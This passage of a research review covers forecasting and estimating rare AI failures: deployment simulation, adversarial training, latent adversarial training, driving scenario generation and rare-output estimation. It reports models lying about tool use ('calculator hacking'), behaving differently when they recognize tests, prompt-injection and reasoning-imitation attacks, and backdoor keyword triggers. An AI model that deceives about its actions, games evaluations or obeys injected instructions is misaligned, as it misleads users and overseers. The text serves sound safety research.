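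Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's data on ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They randomly sampled messages from conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to the sampled message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model judged the replies. After release, they checked each forecast by applying the same judging procedure to real conversations with the new model.

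The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, held between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and it excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

The comparison test was Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The test is adversarial in its choice of prompts, but no live attacker searches for the new model's weaknesses, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about such attacks.

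### Adversarially selected prompts as forecasts

The simplest forecast is whether a type of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

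Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties. The test found no extremist content from any of the models, so it predicted no change, although the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without the ties, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven times out of ten. The simulation had no advantage in the other 14 comparisons, where the changes were small. It was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times.

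Two of the categories show how unreliable the adversarial prompts could be. The figures below are each model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts and its number of failures per 100,000 real replies.

| Model | Hate, Challenging Prompts | Hate, real use | Violent wrongdoing, Challenging Prompts | Violent wrongdoing, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1.8% | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 4.1% | 19.7 |
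| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 2.1% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 2.9% | 15.9 |

For hateful content, the failure rate on adversarial prompts and the rate in real use moved in the same direction at every release, but not in proportion. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 produced hateful content about equally often in real use, even though GPT-5.1 failed on nearly three times as many of the adversarial prompts. For help with violent crimes, the two rates moved in opposite directions at every release. Some of this may be chance, because the real-use rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are based on only about 40 and 50 cases.

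Williams and colleagues also tried to convert the Challenging Prompts results into real failure rates. For each category, they fitted a curve to the three earlier models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. This sometimes worked well. For harassment, the curve predicted 47.6 failures per 100,000 replies, closer to the actual 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. But GPT-5.4 passed every adversarial prompt about non-violent crime, so the curve predicted 0.7, while the simulation predicted 12.0 and the actual rate was 11.4. The adversarial prompts cover places where older models failed, so a new model can do well on all of them and still fail elsewhere.

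### How good the simulation's forecasts were

The researchers registered three hypotheses before they saw how GPT-5.4 behaved in real use. The first was that the simulation would predict failure rates more accurately than assuming they hadn't changed since the previous model. The results didn't support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

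The simulation did beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only categories where the no-change forecast was wrong by at least that factor.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than Challenging Prompts. It was more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers don't treat the result as confirmation, because after seeing the outcomes they found and corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was.

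The simulation's worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a fall, but the rate about tripled.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from that environment. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers think the main problem was a difference in the software that generated the replies, and they have since fixed it.

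Models that use many tools are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed. In a separate test on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used a coding agent, another model imitated the tools. When the imitating model had no extra information, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the imitating model access to the original session, the code, past tool outputs and read-only network services raised this to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

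People's requests can also change. Failure rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during this period. So even a perfect replay of last month's conversations may give the wrong failure rate for next month.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the forecasts were still right about which would misbehave less.

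### When a model recognizes the test

A test can also give the wrong failure rate if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Obvious features such as exam-style questions often revealed that a transcript was a test. Test recognition probably doesn't explain the errors of Challenging Prompts, because those prompts came from real users.

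In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in similar real situations. We might have expected the reverse, with models behaving better because they knew they were being tested, which would make tests too reassuring. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect explanations had opposite effects. A model may therefore fail a test because it misunderstood what the evaluator wanted, and the same failure might be less common in use.

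### Failures too rare for the replay

Replaying conversations can detect only failures that are common enough to appear in the sample. The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies. The audit of real conversations found none, but 0.003% is a fairly high detection floor. A service that sends ten million replies a day could produce a failure just below that rate nearly 300 times a day.

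The floor follows from the sample size of about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a frequency of 0.00286% should appear about 20 times, and has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds of behaviour, so the total chance of missing one is at most 5%. They also assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. The main evidence for this is that the audit would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was relatively common.

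Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest a form of importance sampling that favours conversations in which misbehaviour is likely.

Even that wouldn't help with a failure that depends on a new tool or ability, because the old conversations may contain nothing that triggers it. The researchers therefore still consider traditional tests "crucial for stress-testing and capturing tail risks", even though they were worse at forecasting large changes in ordinary failure rates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise lists deployment simulation and adversarial auditing as separate methods.

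## Whether adversarial training removes rare failures

When testing finds failures, developers will want to train the model to avoid them. Adversarial training usually makes a model harder to break with the attack used to generate the training examples. This does not establish that the model will also fail less often by chance, and few experiments have measured both.

### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues express adversarial training as one optimization problem inside another:

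min over θ of E[max of ℓ(x + δ, y) over δ in S]

Here θ is the model's parameters, which determine the loss ℓ, and S is the perturbation set. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. The developer alternates between them because each update to the model may change which perturbation δ is worst.

If the loss is small for every permitted change, no permitted attack can succeed. No sample of ordinary traffic could give such a strong guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the changes in S and holds only if the attack found the worst of them. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. An attacker who follows gradients is therefore unlikely to find a point with a much higher loss, although isolated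 ones could still exist.

A developer can also train on rare cases without attacking the model, by repeating rare examples in the training data (oversampling), simulating events such as snowstorms, or minimizing a tail measure such as CVaR. These methods use cases that the developer has collected or thought of, whereas an attack searches for new ones and adapts as the model improves. But training against an attack may be wasted on inputs that nobody will ever send.

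### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured both kinds of failure in a text generator. The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth that didn't introduce a physical injury to any character. A language model trained on fan fiction proposed sentences, and a second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each one introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system rejected the sentence and tried another. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury but that the classifier let through.

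The researchers could make the filter very strict because the generator could always propose another sentence. They chose the lowest threshold at which they were confident that readers would prefer the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one at least 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The threshold was about 0.2%, so the filter blocked any sentence that the classifier considered more than 0.2% likely to be harmful. It blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers still preferred the filtered sentences in about 49% of comparisons.

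Ziegler and colleagues then attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained a new one after each. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, and the language model GPT-3 produced another 12,514 by paraphrasing successful attacks. For the last 4,904, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that would lower the score most. Each classifier trained on the same total number of examples, so any improvement had to come from the kind of data and not the amount.

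Contractors took about twice as long to find a failure in the final classifier as in the original one. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures they found in the later classifiers also tended to be less blatant, and more of them involved injuries that the text only implied.

To measure failures that occur by chance, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new story excerpts with randomly generated endings. Human labellers found injuries in 2,447 of them.

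| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated injuries per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| + handwritten attacks | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| + paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| + attacks written with the tool | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The right-hand column, from an early version of the paper, gives an estimate of how often the whole system would output an injury. Some prompts lead to injuries so often that the system needs many attempts to find an acceptable sentence, and these prompts get up to 100 times the usual weight in the estimate. A single missed injury after such a prompt could raise the estimate sharply, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty.

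Adversarial training had doubled the time needed for an attack without measurably changing the failure rate on ordinary stories.

### Too few failures to compare

The original classifier missed so few injuries that even a large improvement would have been hard to detect. All the misses in the table come from four excerpts, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious, a passing mention of a character who had died. The first three classifiers missed that excerpt and the final one caught it. But the final classifier missed a remark that someone hadn't looked well, which the others had caught, so it still missed two in total.

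Suppose adversarial training halved the rate of two misses per 100,000 excerpts. An evaluator who tested the old and new classifiers on separate samples would need about 2.3 million excerpts for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Doubtful labels also matter at failure rates this low, since changing one label could halve a classifier's count of misses.

Loosening the threshold makes failures more common, which makes the classifiers easier to compare. Ziegler and colleagues tried thresholds of up to 10% and still saw no meaningful difference between the classifiers on ordinary stories. This result makes a large benefit from adversarial training less likely, though they could have missed a small one.

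### A later reassessment

Four months after the first version of the paper, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team's original announcement had been too positive. They had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell, and had fallen well short. A colleague had since used the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and the character dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter. Finding this example took about 40 minutes.

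The post attributes the disappointing result partly to the contractors' instructions, which were to push the score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious. Most of their examples were therefore borderline, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks.

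The classifier didn't learn much from these examples either. With the threshold raised to 50%, it labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted attacks as harmless, although about two thirds were injurious. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from recognizing telltale signs of the attackers' writing. A classifier could learn to flag such writing without getting better at recognizing injuries in ordinary stories. But the post doesn't treat the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work, since a larger model and more frequent updates might have worked better.

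An adversarially trained network can misclassify images it has learned well. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) studied an image classifier after adversarial training on CIFAR10. By its measure of how well the network perceives an image, the network had learned the images it got wrong better than the ones it got right, the reverse of what happens in ordinary training. The paper attributes the failures to the boundary between classes, which lies too close to the failing images. Simply training harder on the failures may be the wrong remedy for such a network.

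### Attacks outside the training set

Training against one attack can even make a model more vulnerable to others. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, trained an ImageNet classifier against small pixel changes and then tested it with 18 other kinds of attack. Some training runs improved its accuracy under these attacks, but most of the versions saved during training were less accurate than before. A developer who tested only small pixel changes would not have seen these effects.

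They found a similar problem with backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model. They trained the model to produce a nonsensical string whenever its input contained one of eight keywords, then trained it further on text without the keywords. Under some settings, adversarial training made the model more likely to produce the strings.

A broader search should reduce this danger. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a language model to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The attacking model earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. Training against a single defender often led the attacker to repeat a narrow range of tricks, so the researchers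 used many defenders with different weaknesses.

They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. To check that the model hadn't just memorized them, they trained it on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on settings left out of training entirely, including all coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that it also resisted every attack in a collection people had written for a public competition.

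One especially effective attack imitates the model's reasoning, so the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of such attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, although adversarial training is not the only difference between the two models.

These results are much stronger than those for the injury classifier, and they include attacks and settings that the model hadn't trained on. But they only cover attacks, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. A model that learns to ignore instructions hidden in emails might misread ordinary emails as often as before. Developers could test this by training versions of a model with and without the attacks and replaying the same ordinary conversations with each, much as Williams and colleagues replayed conversations to forecast a new model's behavior.

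### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

If nobody can find the input that causes a failure, ordinary adversarial training can't include it. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this problem by changing the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Let f be the layers up to some point in the model and g the layers after it. The attacker now adds δ to the output of f instead of to the input:

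min over θ of E[max of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) over δ in S]

S now limits the changes an attacker can make to the model's activations. A hidden cue can affect the output only through the activations, so an attacker who changes them directly may be able to produce the same internal state without knowing the cue. For example, many differently worded questions might lead a model to the same mistaken idea of what a patient needs, and one change to the activations could represent them all. But the attacker may also produce states that no real input can cause, and training on these protects against failures that would never happen.

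Casper and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training on a measure that combined accuracy on unaltered inputs with robustness. For the ImageNet classifier, latent training improved this measure 68% more than ordinary training did against the 18 unfamiliar attacks. Its advantage was also 68% for removing backdoors triggered by a patch pasted onto the image, but only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by something already present in certain photographs. That last kind of trigger most resembles a rare natural event, so the large gains against attacks may be weak evidence about failures that happen by chance.

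The researchers also tried latent training on Ziegler and colleagues' injury data, where its advantage was about 1% against both handwritten attacks and backdoors. It did better at removing the keywords' effect from Llama-2 with one dataset and worse with another. Results also depended heavily on which layer the researchers perturbed, and the size of the perturbation has no clear meaning to help a developer choose it.

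*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. A developer using it must know which behaviour to prevent, but still doesn't need an input that causes it.

### Driving hazards and ordinary traffic

Driving researchers have more often tested the same system on both hazards found by search and ordinary scenes. They have also found that adversarial training can backfire. A search designed only to cause collisions may produce scenes in which the car cannot avoid a crash, such as when another vehicle hits it from behind out of a blind spot. According to *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a system trained on such scenes learns little about avoiding accidents and may become overcautious in normal traffic.

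They therefore trained their scenario generator to prefer dangers that a rule-based driver could escape. They also predicted how likely the current system was to succeed in each scene, and used these predictions to choose scenes that matched its ability. The resulting system had fewer collisions and completed more of its routes in both normal and adversarial traffic, and it needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than other methods.

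*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures for two planners, networks that turn camera images into a path for the car. One of them, DiffusionDrive, had already detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, so the researchers concentrated on how it responded to danger. They searched for acceleration and steering that would make one other vehicle collide with the car. For each attack, they looked for an escape path and discarded the scene if there was none. They then trained each planner on 50 of these scenes, mixed with ordinary driving.

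The table compares this method with training on three other kinds of scene, again using 50 of each. The staged hazards are simulated encounters with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. The ordinary rate is how often the planned path would hit something in recorded everyday traffic.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive, staged hazards | SparseDrive, ordinary | DiffusionDrive, staged hazards | DiffusionDrive, ordinary |
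|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.094% | 37.5% | 0.079% |
| Recovery from the car's own errors | 23.8% | 0.114% | 34.7% | 0.090% |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9% | 0.116% | 34.3% | 0.095% |
| Near misses, aimed at no planner | 19.1% | 0.135% | 38.8% | 0.080% |
| Attacks on the planner itself | 12.2% | 0.088% | 19.2% | 0.071% |

Training SparseDrive on attacks aimed at it roughly halved its collisions in staged hazards and barely changed its collision rate in ordinary traffic. Training it on the other scenes also made it safer in staged hazards, but its collision rate in ordinary traffic went up.

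Even attacks on a different planner helped DiffusionDrive much less. It collided in 30.8% of staged hazards after training on attacks against SparseDrive, compared with 19.2% after training on attacks against itself. Training on near-miss scenes lowered its collision rate from 1.67% to 0.63% in a separate test of similar near misses, the best result of any method, but did not reduce its collisions in staged hazards.

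A large drop in collisions during rare hazards can barely change the overall collision rate. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that dangerous interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time. If the staged hazards were typical of that time, reducing SparseDrive's collisions in them by 15.8 percentage points would lower its overall rate by at most 0.0003 × 15.8, or about 0.005 points. An equally small rise in ordinary traffic would cancel the benefit. SparseDrive's ordinary rate had a standard deviation of 0.020 points between training runs, about four times the possible reduction, so the experiment can't show whether the planner would crash less often overall. The calculation is rough because the two tests count collisions differently, and real dangers may be easier to escape than staged ones.

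Other recent studies have a similar design. *RiskStage* (2026) trained three planners on generated hazards and reduced their collision rates on 119 new hazards by 8.6% to 12.5% in relative terms. It also reports safer planning in the unaltered scenes. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a 3.1% lower collision rate in simulation, then tests the system on real street images with a hidden risk, such as a pedestrian standing by the roadside. For robots, *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail to handle it, and uses those shapes for further training. Because the shapes are chosen to cause failures, a robot's success on them doesn't indicate how often it would drop objects in a warehouse.

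*Adv-BMT* (2025) comes closer to measuring natural failures. It trained a driving system on 500 recorded scenes with added collisions, then tested it on 100 unmodified recordings and 100 scenes with generated collisions, and reports improvement on both. But 100 recordings are too few to measure rare failures. Even a system with no collisions in all 100 could still crash in up to 3% of such scenes, at 95% confidence.

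## Estimating language model failures too rare to observe

A model that passes 1,000 tests might fail once in 10,000 queries or once in a billion. To tell these rates apart, evaluators have to estimate the probability of a failure they have never seen.

Estimating rare failures is more complicated for language models because they usually write by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. The same query can therefore get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it (input rarity) or because the model seldom produces it even on an input that can cause it (output rarity).

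Suppose that the medicine assistant gives dangerous advice once in a million queries. It might fail every time on one question in a million and never on the others, or it might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time, whatever the question. Random testing would give the same failure rate in both cases. But if each user repeated their question 100 times, the share who received dangerous advice at least once would still be one in a million in the first case and about one in 10,000 in the second. An attacker in the first case would succeed immediately after finding a bad question, while an attacker in the second could repeat any question until the assistant failed.

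The elicitation probability p(x) is the probability that a fixed query x produces a given behaviour when the model's output is sampled. The overall failure probability is the average of p(x) over the reference distribution, E[p(x)], so an evaluator who knows only this average can't tell how much of the rarity comes from the choice of query and how much from the sampling of outputs.

### Rare inputs to a model without randomness

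*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied input rarity on its own. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each input had only one output. The rare event was the model choosing a particular target token, which was harmless but stood in for a failure.

The experiments used three very small models and eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of random English words. To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so even the most common target would appear less than once on average in a random sample of that size. The reference values for the rarest targets are rough, because a model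 produces a one-in-a-billion token about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that produce the target. One adjusts the probability of each input token according to its average effect on the target's score. The other replaces one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. Both give an estimate of zero if they find no input that produces the target.

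Their alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such an input. In the most accurate version, they recorded the model's last internal activation on n random inputs and split each activation into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined every first part with every second part, giving n² artificial activations, and counted how many would produce the target. With 65,000 inputs, there are over four billion combinations, enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. But uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other, so some of these combinations might never occur in the real model.

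Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat random sampling. The ranking depends on how the researchers scored errors, though. For a true probability p and an estimate q, their loss was:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A tenfold underestimate has a loss of 6.7, a tenfold overestimate has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't normally know.

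Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. They also applied multilevel splitting to the model's activations. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, splitting was more accurate than activation extrapolation on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. That bias might suit someone checking for catastrophic failures better than someone who has to investigate every alarm.

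### Estimation as a complement to adversarial training

A developer who can estimate a failure's probability can train the model to reduce that probability. Wu and Hilton point out that this is essentially adversarial training if the estimate comes from importance sampling. Conversely, a red-teaming method can serve as an estimator whenever the evaluator can compute the importance weights. Activation extrapolation doesn't correspond to any red-teaming method, so it could offer a new way to reduce rare failures. Wu and Hilton's experiments tested only the estimates, not training models to reduce the estimated probabilities.

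They give an example in which an output's probability is easy to estimate even though searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, so a red team would fail. But an evaluator can treat the output as random and estimate the probability of any given hash as one in 2^256.

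A model that fails only on a cue its testers can't construct poses a similar problem. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability, and estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour under it. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could never meet it by accident.

No one can yet estimate failures too rare to observe in a large language model. Later work from the Alignment Research Center, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), shows that a method without sampling can be much more efficient than random sampling for simple, untrained neural networks with random weights.

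### Failures concentrated in a few inputs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, estimated how rare failure-causing inputs are for larger models whose answers do involve chance. They turned nine school maths problems into templates in which the names and numbers could vary. Each template had about 100,000 versions, all equally likely under the reference distribution. To filter out bad luck in sampling, they took the majority answer from several attempts at each version, so a failure meant that the model's usual answer was wrong.

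The failures clustered heavily. In three examples, a single value of one variable accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. One model repeatedly got a problem about sugar and water wrong when the ratio contained exactly one cup of water, because it needlessly converted the cup into teaspoons. Another often miscalculated when the problem involved the fraction 2/7.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn which values caused failures, then tested those values more often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this took 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. That result used the majority of 16 answers, and with the majority of four, the reduction on the same template was only 1.06-fold. Across the 17 combinations of model and template reported with the most votes, the median reduction was about 4.6-fold and the second largest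 was 17-fold (with a tenth of the final tests drawn uniformly). These figures assume the most efficient sample sizes, which an evaluator wouldn't know in advance.

Still, the estimates showed differences that ordinary accuracy scores would miss. On one template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on 0.0614% of versions and gpt-oss-20b on 0.0254%. Both models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often. On a test of 1,000 random versions, Qwen would have a 54% chance of a perfect score and gpt-oss a 78% chance.

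Ordinary use is harder to test than these templates because an evaluator of the medicine assistant has no list of variables that covers everything patients might ask. Patients also usually get one answer rather than the majority answer from 16 samples, so they get the random variation that the vote removes. Kim and colleagues expect their method to help less without the vote, or when a model's errors are spread across many inputs.

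### Asking the same question thousands of times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the randomness that a majority vote removes. They used 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, with no wording to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always chooses the most likely token, and 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

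| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 would be included 63% of the time, although a user who asked once would almost certainly get a safe answer.

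Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did equally well under greedy decoding. With a few random answers per request, Llama responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 answers per request it responded harmfully to more. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many times people can try. The order can reverse like this when one model has a few serious weaknesses and the other has many slight ones. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer 1% of the time to a tenth of requests and never to the rest, while model B does so 0.01% of the time to every request. After ten tries per request, we would expect A to have failed on about 1% of requests and B on 0.1%. After 10,000 tries, we would expect A to have failed on 10% and B on 63%.

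*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for how risk grows with the number of tries. It assumes that elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After many tries N, the share of queries that have not yet produced a failure is approximately:

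C · N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. A small α means many queries have elicitation probabilities close to zero, so extra tries help less. For example, if α is 0.5, 100 times as many tries cuts the share of unbroken queries to a tenth.

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that produced harmful ones more often. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers could be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

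The researchers could not reliably check estimates of much smaller probabilities, because 10,000 ordinary answers usually contain no failure that rare, and the comparison left out requests whose answers contained none. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge to label the answers. So far they have tested it only on single questions and answers, not on long conversations.

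Input rarity and output rarity can also interact. For one request, using the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in seven million to one in 700, though none of the rewordings was designed as an attack. Across requests, ordinary sampling produced harmful answers sooner with the riskiest rewordings, as the estimates had predicted.

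### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, checked their method on much rarer outputs by choosing events whose probabilities they could measure another way. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular token in the text that a small model writes after a fixed prompt. For a token v:

P(v appears) = E[sum over steps of p(v | text so far) · u]

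Here u is 1 until v appears and 0 afterwards. At every step, the model gives v some probability even when it outputs another token. Adding up these probabilities gives a positive number for every text, so the researchers could estimate the chance of v without waiting for it to appear. For the rarest events, with probabilities near one in a billion, the standard error of this reference value was about 1%. Counting appearances of v would take around 100 billion texts to reach an error of 10%.

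This shortcut doesn't work for most real failures. For example, many different sequences of actions could lead an agent to delete important data, so an evaluator can't add up their probabilities. Yang and colleagues therefore used the shortcut only to check their estimates.

To make the estimates, they trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often while staying close to the original, then used the copy for importance sampling. With N texts from the copy, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true probability, is:

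(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the copy's texts that contain the event, and D measures how much the copy distorts the relative frequencies of the different ways the event can happen. Training the copy harder raises r but can also raise D if the copy starts to produce the event in only one kind of sentence. Yang and colleagues adjusted the training automatically to balance the two.

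They then made repeated estimates for 60 events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, using 128 texts each time. On average, 95% of an event's estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For a true probability of one in 100 million, that range runs from about one in 1.5 billion to one in seven million. This is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure, but not to detect that a failure has become twice as common.

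For events rarer than one in ten million, the method used over 800 times less computing than random sampling on average, including the computing used to train the copy. For common events, training the copy takes more computing than it saves. Random sampling used about 59 times less computing for one sequence of words with a probability of 0.26%. A competing method by Dorman and Gillman, which makes repeated small changes to a text, found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even with somewhat more computing.

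The copy may still miss some ways of failing, and Yang and colleagues warn that they can't detect this from the weights they observe. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares importance sampling with an extrapolation method that measures failures in a less safe version of the model and uses the local trend to estimate the original model's failure rate. Importance sampling was more accurate for short expressions, which could fail in only one way. On longer code that could fail in several ways, it sometimes made large errors that extrapolation avoided. Real misbehaviour probably resembles the longer code more than the appearance of a single token.

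### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined both kinds of rarity. They measured the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred queries and used them to forecast the highest probability among tens of thousands.

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, but low probabilities can add up too. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

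To forecast the highest elicitation probability, the researchers first convert each p into a score that rises with p and has no upper or lower limit:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values tends towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type. The probability that a Gumbel variable exceeds a high value ψ is:

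1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − m)/s)) ≈ exp(−(ψ − m)/s)

Here m and s set the distribution's location and spread. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in ψ. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then among the highest scores:

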